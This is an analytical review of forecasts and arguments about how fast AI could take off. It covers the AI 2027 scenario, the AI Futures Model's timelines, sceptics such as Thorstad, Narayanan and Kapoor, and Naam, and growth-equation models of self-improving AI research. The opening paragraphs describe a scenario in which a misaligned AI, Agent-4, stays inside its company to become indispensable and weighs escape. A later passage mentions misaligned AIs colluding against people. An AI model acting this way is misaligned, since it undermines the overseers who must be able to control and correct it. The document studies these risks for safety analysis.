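This story differs from the classic argument more than it may seem to. People notice Agent-4's mistakes but carry on because they fear that China will overtake them, so Agent-4 doesn't need the perfect concealment that the classic argument assumes. Agent-4 also doesn't escape from the company, because it gains more by staying and becoming indispensable. Lifland reasons that the leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the systems it left there, and somebody might catch it.

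But the story also lacks a protection that Christiano's argument seems to offer: years of living with weaker, world-changing AI before people could lose control. Lifland places the point of no return in late 2027, before the factories expand, when the physical economy still looks much as it does now. Kokotajlo has long argued that this order of events is likely. Smooth growth in AI's abilities is therefore not enough to reassure us, because Christiano's hopes also require the use of AI to spread at about the same speed.

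The single American leader is less central to the story. When the authors began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed it would stay ahead. By the time they published, the race looked closer, but changing the number of companies would have meant rewriting everything that followed. Lifland now thinks they could have foreseen the closer race, because OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using more computing power, which others could also buy.

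He expects that having several close competitors would reduce some risks and increase others. Companies would release their best models sooner, so the public would know more about what AI could do, and no single company could easily take power. But the companies would race each other as well as China. Even a close race might have one winner, if the government came to rely on one company's AI and that company used its influence to crush the rest.

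### The AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* came with numerical forecasts, and the group later replaced the method behind them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on the last day of December, simulates progress in three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's trend in time horizons to find the date, then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, for the help that AI gives to its own developers, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.
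2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and makes human AI researchers obsolete.
3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI improves itself without human help until it reaches superintelligence or runs out of possible gains. The group counts an AI as superintelligent when its advantage over the best humans is twice the best humans' advantage over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

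Research taste has its own stage in the model because coding alone soon stops helping. A company with unlimited coders would still have limited chips for experiments, and Lifland recalled that infinite coding labour speeds up research only about 15 times in the model. Better taste helps with this limit because researchers learn more from each experiment.

The simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more chips arrive. With Lifland's settings, better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last in 38 per cent of runs. In the median run, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, such as robots building chip factories, he gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within one year and a 60 per cent chance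 within three.

These results depend heavily on one judgement, how quickly AI improves at research taste. AI Futures Project reports that with Kokotajlo's settings, the step from automated coder to superintelligence takes about one year. With Lifland's lower estimate of that rate and no other change, it would take 1.75 years. Nobody had measured the rate well when Kokotajlo and Lifland chose their numbers.

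The new model moved full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. For the larger figure, which compares January 2027 with December 2031, the group divided the delay like this:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help to research before coding is fully automatic | 2 years |
| Chips and staff at the leading project grow more slowly | 1 year |
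| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates, mainly of trends in time horizons | 1 year |

The two-year item was largely a mistake. In the old model, AI that doubled researchers' productivity also permanently doubled the pace of software improvement. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so the same help produces less over time. A bug in the model also exaggerated how much AI was helping in the years before full automation. Most of the revision therefore came from correcting the reasoning, and little from disappointing real-world results.

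Newspapers gave a different account, with the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reporting that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034. Lifland told Filan that the figures on the model's front page came from Lifland's own settings, and that journalists had mistaken them for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, had moved only from 2028 to 2030.

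### The 2026 revisions

Within three months the forecasts had shifted earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited faster growth in time horizons, which the two forecasters now expected to double about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years to one.

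| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The April 2025 dates are for a somewhat more demanding milestone, a superhuman coder. Even so, after a year of new evidence and a rebuilt model, both men's forecasts were close to where they had started and still two years apart.

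The August revision brought the dates slightly closer again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, 2026) added two ways to predict when an automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at those companies work because of AI. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2 in August 2026 and thought it would be about 20 when AI could replace the engineers. He assumed that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months. Rising from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

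The starting value is very uncertain. If engineers were working only 1.2 times as fast in August 2026, the same calculation gives a date one year later. If they were working four times as fast, as staff at Anthropic reported, it gives September 2027. Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that time horizons, revenue and uplift all led to similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the settings for all three and concede that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views. Halstead thought the model too confident and gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

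They also made takeoff somewhat slower. The earlier version let each software improvement take effect at once, but developers usually have to train a new model before they benefit from it. All these forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027* against events. In April it estimated that the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in August it raised the estimate to 70 to 90 per cent. Some of that rise may come from the grading, because the group dropped several older predictions between the two estimates. It judged the early-2026 chapter on coding very accurate and the six-month Chinese lag roughly right. The biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the group had chosen to measure it. The group also saw no sign that China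 had merged its AI projects, and judged that real companies' security was worse than OpenBrain's.

These grades cover only the scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026. Its most distinctive prediction is that in 2027 AI takes over AI research and progress becomes several times faster, and good grades for the earlier years are limited evidence about that. They do show that the scenario was not wildly wrong about how fast AI would advance before then, a pace many readers in 2025 thought absurd.

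### Whether a gradual takeoff can still produce one winner

People who expect gradual progress often conclude that nobody will dominate, because other projects will always be only slightly behind and can form a coalition against the leader. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disagreed. He imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many projects, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that in the past, a state 30 years ahead in technology could gain a decisive advantage over others. The equivalent lead would be three years at 10 times the speed, or about four months at 100 times. A project could keep such a lead by using everyone else's published ideas and hoarding its own.

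However, the followers speed up too. If the leader is one year ahead when progress becomes ten times as fast everywhere at once, its lead is still only one year's worth of progress at the old pace, which a follower can now cover in about five weeks. Kokotajlo came to accept this as a serious flaw. He still thought that a gradual takeoff could produce a dominant power, but agreed that this becomes less likely the more widely the acceleration spreads.

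His original conclusion survives if each developer speeds up only when its own AI is good enough:

| Who becomes ten times as fast | Leader's advantage on the calendar | Leader's advantage in years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the same moment | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| Each developer when its own AI reaches the necessary level | 1 year | 10 years |

Which row applies depends largely on what the leader does with its AI. If it sells access to its best systems, other developers can use them for their own research and the whole field speeds up. If it keeps them for its own researchers, its rivals have to wait until they can build something as good. A company that relies on the software loop could stay secretive for a while, though it would give up revenue that it might need for chips. Secrecy would be much harder in a takeoff that depends on factories and suppliers all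 over the world.

Kokotajlo's argument fails if AI makes technology leak ten times as fast as before. In *AI 2027*, one successful theft erases months of OpenBrain's lead, which shows how that could happen. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo no longer expected any company to be as far ahead as OpenBrain. Lifland, who also expects a close race, pointed out that two months would still be a wide gap during a fast takeoff. The leader's AI would get so much more out of each chip that it might buy its competitors' chips.

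## The case for slow, uneven progress by many fallible systems

Christiano and the AI Futures Project reject parts of the classic argument, but they still expect AI to transform the world within a few years of matching human researchers. Other writers doubt that change will be so fast, or that a single system will cause it. Hanson looks at how improvements spread between firms, and the engineer Eric Drexler looks at the kind of systems developers have reason to build. Thorstad questions whether rapid growth can last. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to how long organisations take to adopt a new technology.

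Anyone who accepts one of these arguments can still reject the others. Hanson, for example, denies that one project would get far ahead of everyone else, but he does not rule out very fast growth. His *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) considers a future in which world output doubles every month or even faster.

### Hanson on shared improvements

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools each help improve the others. It works in secret for years, then emerges with products so good that it takes over one industry after another. Hanson thought investors should be very sceptical of such a company. His real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory built tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better tools. The tools were good, but the laboratory never got far ahead of the rest of the industry,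 and other firms took up its ideas.

Hanson argues that most progress consists of many small improvements, and that any one team finds few of them and gets the rest by buying, copying or trading. Suppose AI researchers worldwide find 1,000 equally useful improvements in a year, and the leading project finds 50 of them. If the leader keeps its own 50 secret and still uses everyone else's, it has 1,000 against its rivals' 950, an advantage of about 5 per cent. If its rivals respond by withholding theirs, it has only its own 50.

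A project can therefore get far ahead only if it finds most of the improvements itself, or a few that matter far more than the rest. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each making an AI twice as effective, would make it about a million times as effective, but he saw nothing like that in the history of AI. But if AI did the research, a company whose systems found 900 of the 1,000 improvements could keep them secret and have ten times as many as its rivals.

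Events since 2008 support Hanson's view that AI projects would share their advances, but not his view that progress would depend on a large stock of hand-made parts. He admired Cyc, whose staff entered facts about the world by hand, but systems that learned from text later overtook it. A few general methods, applied with more and more computing power, mattered more than such parts. Researchers published many of these methods, so no single project kept the benefit to itself.

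### Drexler's services and networks of agents

Drexler questioned whether there would be a single powerful agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. A translation service, for example, takes a text, returns a translation and stops. It does not need money, allies or protection from shutdown to do this well.

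AI research could work the same way. One service would propose designs for a new model, another would write the training code, another would test the result, and people would decide what to release. Each generation of services could help build the next one very quickly, yet no system would rewrite itself or pursue a long-term goal. Drexler's view is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff. He also argued that developers could have differently built systems check each other's work, because such systems could not easily collude. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, expect misaligned AIs to cooperate against people.

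The weakness in Drexler's picture is that customers often want agents. A business that would otherwise have to coordinate forty services may prefer one system that plans the whole job and works on it for days. Companies now sell such systems. Owners can still limit an agent's budget, access and working time, but they have to keep choosing to do so, and every limit makes the agent less useful.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the possibility that AGI will first appear as a patchwork, in which a network of agents has general ability but no single agent does. An agent that is good at contract law might hire one that is good at statistics, which might pay a third to collect data. Testing each agent separately for safety would miss what the network can do, and the network could become an AGI without any developer having launched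 one. In *AI Colonies Are Coming*, Giansiracusa (2026) similarly describes the frontier of AI as what a colony of models can accomplish together.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade with each other inside controlled markets with audits, reputation records, human oversight, and restricted access to the outside world. They think a network could be dangerous even if none of its members dominates. A network could also produce a unipolar outcome if it consisted of, say, ten thousand copies of one model working for one company, since the copies would share the same faults and might act as a single system. Agents with different designs and owners might instead check one another.

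### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Neither Hanson nor Drexler gives much reason to expect AI itself to improve slowly, but Thorstad does. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, though he doubts that it would then keep accelerating until it far surpasses us. In the philosopher David Chalmers's version of that idea, the AI ends up at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse.

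Thorstad begins by arguing that a takeoff lasting only months is an unusual claim that needs unusually strong evidence. A quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so a takeoff of months requires growth that speeds up and then stays fast through many doublings.

His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Chip-makers kept up Moore's law, doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, only by putting in far more effort, because each unit of research was eighteen times less productive by the end.

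His third reason is bottlenecks. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. His fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Lastly, Thorstad argues that enormous gains in computing have brought modest gains in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power led only to linear improvement. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

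This final argument depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating the same opponent. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, and one rated 800 points above has odds of about a hundred to one. Thorstad invited his critics to supply a measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared after his paper, is a reasonable candidate, though completing longer tasks is not the same as being more intelligent.

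### The burden of proof

Given these obstacles, Thorstad thinks that supporters of an intelligence explosion have to show why growth would continue, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom does.

Chalmers's argument relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A 10 per cent gain in one generation would therefore bring a gain of 10 per cent or more in the next. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries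 were probably more intelligent than Turing and never designed a computer.

Thorstad also examines each of Bostrom's other reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion. Better hardware, larger collections of data and improved simulations of human brains are all plausible, but nothing shows that they would take AI from human level to superintelligence. For example, an AI might learn a lot from the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has the library, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that one missing insight might be enough, or that general reasoning might suddenly take over from specialised methods. These suggestions describe how an explosion could happen without giving evidence that it will.

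Thorstad's most specific criticism is of Bostrom's fastest growth model, in which recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. Bostrom justified the model by supposing that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and better software. But the effort behind Moore's law had grown enormously, and more transistors do not mean proportionately more intelligence.

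### Growth despite diminishing returns

Thorstad's own figure for chips illustrates the main reply to him. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over about 21 doublings of chip capacity, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress would slow down. But if the researchers are programs running on the chips they improve, as Yudkowsky supposed, the workforce doubles with each doubling of capacity while the work grows by only 14 per cent. Each doubling then takes about 57 per cent as long as the last, so progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find.

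This example is too generous to be a forecast, because it assumes that factories produce the new chips immediately and that another copy of an AI is as useful as another human researcher. Copies share the same training and blind spots, so the thousandth copy may add much less than the second. But the example does show that diminishing returns alone do not rule out acceleration, which depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

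Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a similar point about the whole economy in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). If AI can do most human work, some of the output can pay for more AI workers, who produce more output. Standard growth models predict accelerating growth under these conditions, even with strong diminishing returns to research. Thorstad's paper treats such economic claims as a separate, weaker thesis, which is fair, because a booming economy would not by itself show that AI could overpower people.

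*Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote, defends the singularity hypothesis by dividing it into a strong and a weak version. The weak version predicts only a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. It is much easier to support, and the paper argues that it is nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly and quickly cause changes that matter for safety.

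Thorstad's objection to growth without limit still holds despite these replies. Forethought strengthens it by considering generation time, which is how long one pass through the feedback loop takes. Growth can approach infinity on a fixed date only if generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every new model takes at least two months to train, there can be no more than six generations in a year, however good each one is. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so this limit does not rule out an alarming takeoff.

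His criticism of Chalmers is also right. His criticism of Bostrom is partly right. Bostrom was wrong to assume constant effort, but correcting that mistake slows the acceleration in the chip example without stopping it. The argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer, because extra AI researchers don't help if progress is limited by work they can't speed up.

Thorstad adds that people who expect a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion still have to explain how a less powerful AI could cause one. He notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not destroy humanity, so hacking and manipulation may not be enough either. This is a reasonable demand of anyone who expects a long, slow takeoff, but it is less of a problem for the weak version of the singularity hypothesis, in which AI might still become far more capable within a few years.

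### AI as normal technology

The gap between what AI can do and how widely people use it is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). By "normal," Narayanan and Kapoor mean that people should think of AI as a tool that society adopts and controls, rather than as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future, and recommend how to treat it.

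The case for slow, uneven progress depends partly on a distinction between ability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is what it can change in the world. Power also depends on access to money, machinery, information and legal authority. An AI might diagnose diseases better than any doctor and still treat nobody, because no hospital has connected it to patients' records and no law allows it to prescribe. On this view, people can keep a very able system from becoming powerful by limiting what it is allowed to do.

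Power also takes time to build up. In his slides, Narayanan describes language models leading first to products such as AI code editors, then to early uses such as creating simple apps, and only later to changes in habits and organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stages to take decades wherever mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulators limit the speed of change. They also warn against inferring economic effects from benchmarks. A model that passes a professional exam shows progress in methods, but it may not work reliably as a product in a workplace.

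The thesis became more popular after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published the following month, Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, evidence from new models can hardly count against their view, though evidence about adoption can. They have announced that an expanded version of the essay will be their next book.

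In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) links uneven adoption to how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper. If use doubles when the price halves, total spending stays the same, and information technology's share of the economy has in fact been roughly constant for decades. If use quadruples instead, spending doubles, and AI could eventually take over the economy. If use rises more slowly, AI may transform coding and mathematics while leaving many other fields largely untouched. In November 2026 Quiggin found this outcome a little more plausible than AI taking over the economy, though he thought nobody could be sure.

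The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe are real in medicine, law and transport, but much shorter inside an AI company. Its engineers like new software, its managers want to beat their competitors, and no regulator has to approve each use. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged. Adoption elsewhere could therefore be slow while AI research speeds up.

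Restricting an AI's power also depends on people wanting to restrict it. A company that gives its agents more authority than its rivals do may gain customers, at least until something goes wrong. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the essay it criticizes is popular mainly because people, including the critique's author, would like it to be true. The reasons for the essay's popularity have no bearing on whether hospitals will adopt AI quickly, even if the critique is right about them.

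### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who predicted the boom in cheap solar power, estimated that the self-improvement loop in AI research would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam 2026). In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, that would put *k* at about 0.1 to 0.2. A 10 per cent improvement in AI would lead to a further 1 or 2 per cent, then to much less, for a total of between 11 and 12.5 per cent.

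Naam's estimate draws on a model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by the economist Cheryl Wu (2026). Wu multiplies the elasticities around each feedback loop and concludes that the loops are currently too weak to keep accelerating by themselves. But they appear to be getting stronger. If their strength doubled every year, a fivefold gap would close in a little over two years and a tenfold gap in a little over three. Naam's figure is therefore a much weaker argument against an explosion by 2030 than against one now.

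He also used data from OpenAI, whose researchers had increased their use of AI 124-fold, measured by the amount of text the models processed, but were running only 1.6 times as many experiments each. That is about 7 per cent more experiments for each doubling in AI use. The comparison may understate the benefit, because a shortage of chips can limit the number of experiments while AI makes each one more useful. But it does show that growth in AI activity is a misleading measure of growth in research.

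Several other sceptics agreed with parts of Naam's case. *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March, predicted that AI coding assistants would bring a year or more of rapid progress, but no fast takeoff. Naam also expected AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how quickly it will get there, and Naam's argument is almost entirely about speed. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

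Naam's claim that progress showed no sign of accelerating has held up worst. In November METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's AI had improved as much in the past year as it previously would have in two, and that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. But Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that AI progress had sped up. They agreed with Naam that each further gain takes more resources than the last, and they considered an explosion unlikely.

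A faster pace does not refute Naam's main claim. AI could double the speed of research, which would then stay at that level if harder problems offset all later gains. To refute the claim, someone would have to show that each improvement in AI is producing a larger one without more chips or staff.

In October, Naam (2026) argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents help a group finish more work sooner but do much less to help it solve harder problems. The best-known counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which many people credit to a large group of agents. That success does not show how much the number of agents mattered, since a few agents might have found the same solution more slowly. Naam's evidence also does not settle what a network of specialists could do, because he mainly considered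 adding more agents in parallel.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to make the same kind of progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. In both fields, he argues, AI can check its answers, practise thousands of times and combine ideas from distant areas. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he predicts superintelligence by 2030 but concedes that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. His comparison is reasonable for research problems with quick, reliable tests. But a new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, and finding out may require thousands of chips for weeks, whereas a computer can check a formal proof without training anything.

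## Whether AI can sustain the acceleration of AI research

Naam and Patel disagree about whether each improvement in AI will lead to a larger one. The answer depends on how quickly AI adds to AI research effort and how quickly that research gets harder. Economists have tried to estimate both rates from the industry's limited records.

### The growth equation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month to illustrate when research would accelerate. Two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two copies. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1, and the whole endless series would finish within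 eight months. Research accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce doubles each time.

A standard equation from the economics of innovation describes the same contest. In it, *L* is research labour and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less training computation to reach a given level of ability.

Rate of improvement in *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

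Lambda (λ) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Beta (β) measures how quickly research gets harder as *A* rises, like rising recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). With a fixed human staff and a β of 0.5, growth slows by 29 per cent every time *A* doubles.

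Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that *L* grows in step with *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and it rises if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6, the results are:

| β | Growth rate each time *A* doubles | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes about six months | Time for the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises 7% | 45 months | 22 months |
| 0.6 | stays the same | 60 months | 60 months |
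| 0.7 | falls 7% | 84 months | 14 years |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, and even the fading case reaches that point in seven years. The cases differ far more over the next ten doublings, so a small error in either parameter could turn a forecast of explosion into one of stagnation.

Researchers can estimate the balance from historical data, before AI takes over the research. When growth is steady, the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of research effort equals λ ÷ β, a ratio economists call the returns to research. It is 1.2 in the top row of the table and about 0.86 in the bottom row, and anything above 1 means acceleration once AI does the work. But the historical data come from human researchers, so the method assumes that AI labour will run into the same diminishing returns.

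### Adding up the feedback paths

AI does only part of the research today, and better algorithms can help research in several ways. Wu, Tom Cunningham of METR and seven co-authors built a more general test in the September 2026 paper that Naam used. They draw each quantity as a point and each influence as an arrow, and give every arrow an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent. They multiply the elasticities along each path to get its strength, then add up the strengths of all the paths that lead from algorithmic efficiency back to its own improvement. If the total exceeds one, progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

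In the simple equation, existing efficiency (*A*) affects the rate of further improvement in two ways. It directly affects how easy further improvement is, with an elasticity of 1 − β. It also increases AI labour, since a 1 per cent rise in *A* adds 1 per cent to *L*, which adds λ per cent to the rate of improvement. The total elasticity is 1 − β + λ, which is 1.1 when β is 0.5 and 0.9 when β is 0.7.

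To apply the test to real laboratories, Wu and colleagues measured ability with an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and the resources that go into research had both been tripling every year. In Epoch's data, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For AI alone to supply the next tripling of research effort, those seven points must triple research productivity, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent, compounded continuously.

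Nobody has measured the actual productivity gain per point well. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

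The economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also describes tasks that people do, and labour is only one input to research. Naam's much larger gap, where the loop must be five to ten times as strong, would follow if AI had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over the same period. But 9 per cent is an average, and the economists see ample evidence that the figure has been rising. The latest models may add more per point than those of 2025 did.

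The threshold is just as uncertain as the figure they compare it with. Wu and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and replacing theirs with each of the others gives very different answers:

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 42% |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 18% |
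| Initial training (their choice) | 3 times | 15% |
| All of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 13% |
| All of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 7% |

If the last row is right, 9 per cent is already enough. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold in 2026, which would raise every figure in the right-hand column. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the loop falls short today, and even weaker evidence that it will fall short next year.

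If the software loop fails the test, acceleration could still come by other routes. Better AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. Adding these slower routes to the software loop can raise the total above one.

### Narrow and broad ability

AI can also pass the test without becoming better at everything. Wu and colleagues separate skill at improving algorithms (narrow ability) from the skills that make AI useful across the economy (broad ability). Only narrow ability feeds back into AI research. An AI could therefore improve its own algorithms faster and faster while its skill at running a business or treating patients rose slowly.

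Differences in training data make this plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that after 2028 the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, AI can get around the shortage by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that work. In biology, it may have to wait for real-world results, which are slower and more expensive to get.

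This split matters for the takeover argument, which requires an AI that is skilled at deceiving people and acting in the physical world as well as at AI research. But a system that is good only at algorithms could discover a way to learn new subjects from very few examples, and its other abilities would then catch up quickly.

Even narrow progress could speed up only briefly. If AI can improve only some parts of the training process, the rest become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

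### Forethought's estimates

The most detailed forecast of a software-only explosion comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The forecast starts once AI has fully automated AI research, and it assumes that the number of chips stays constant. It gives about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, will fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years will.

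One of the main inputs is the returns to research. The best data came from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought then adjusted the image-recognition figure to fit the scenario:

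| Adjustment | Returns to research afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after their initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as the easy improvements run out | 1.2 |

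The final range was 0.4 to 3.6, and the adjustments matter more than the data. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Forethought chose 2. Using 1.7 instead, with no other change, would make the final figure about 1.0, the threshold between acceleration and fading.

The forecast for three years of progress depends less on the returns to research than on the initial jump in speed when AI takes over. Forethought put this jump at between 2 and 32 times the recent pace of software progress, with a median of 8. Since it attributes half of all AI progress to software, an eightfold jump that lasts a year amounts to four years of overall progress. With the median settings, each later doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. Strong and lasting returns matter much more for the forecast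 of ten years of progress.

The evidence for the initial jump is mostly opinion. One source was a survey of five researchers, whose answers implied a jump of 10 to 28 times, depending on the question's wording. Forethought chose a lower figure to be cautious. It also acknowledged that weaker AI would have made many of the easy improvements before full automation. A version in which AI takes over gradually, with more favourable settings for returns and for how far software can improve, left the chance of three years of progress in one year almost unchanged and raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32 per cent. Forethought describes all this as a rough calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

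Progress could be alarmingly fast even if returns were below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, returns are 0.7 and the first doubling after automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. Whether returns exceed 1 therefore matters more for how far progress goes than for whether the first year is dangerous.

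Other estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Chan and colleagues cite central figures of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else limited progress. They judge that AI has not yet reached the point where this could begin, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

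### Better AI or more copies

All these estimates assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would match the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given number of chips.

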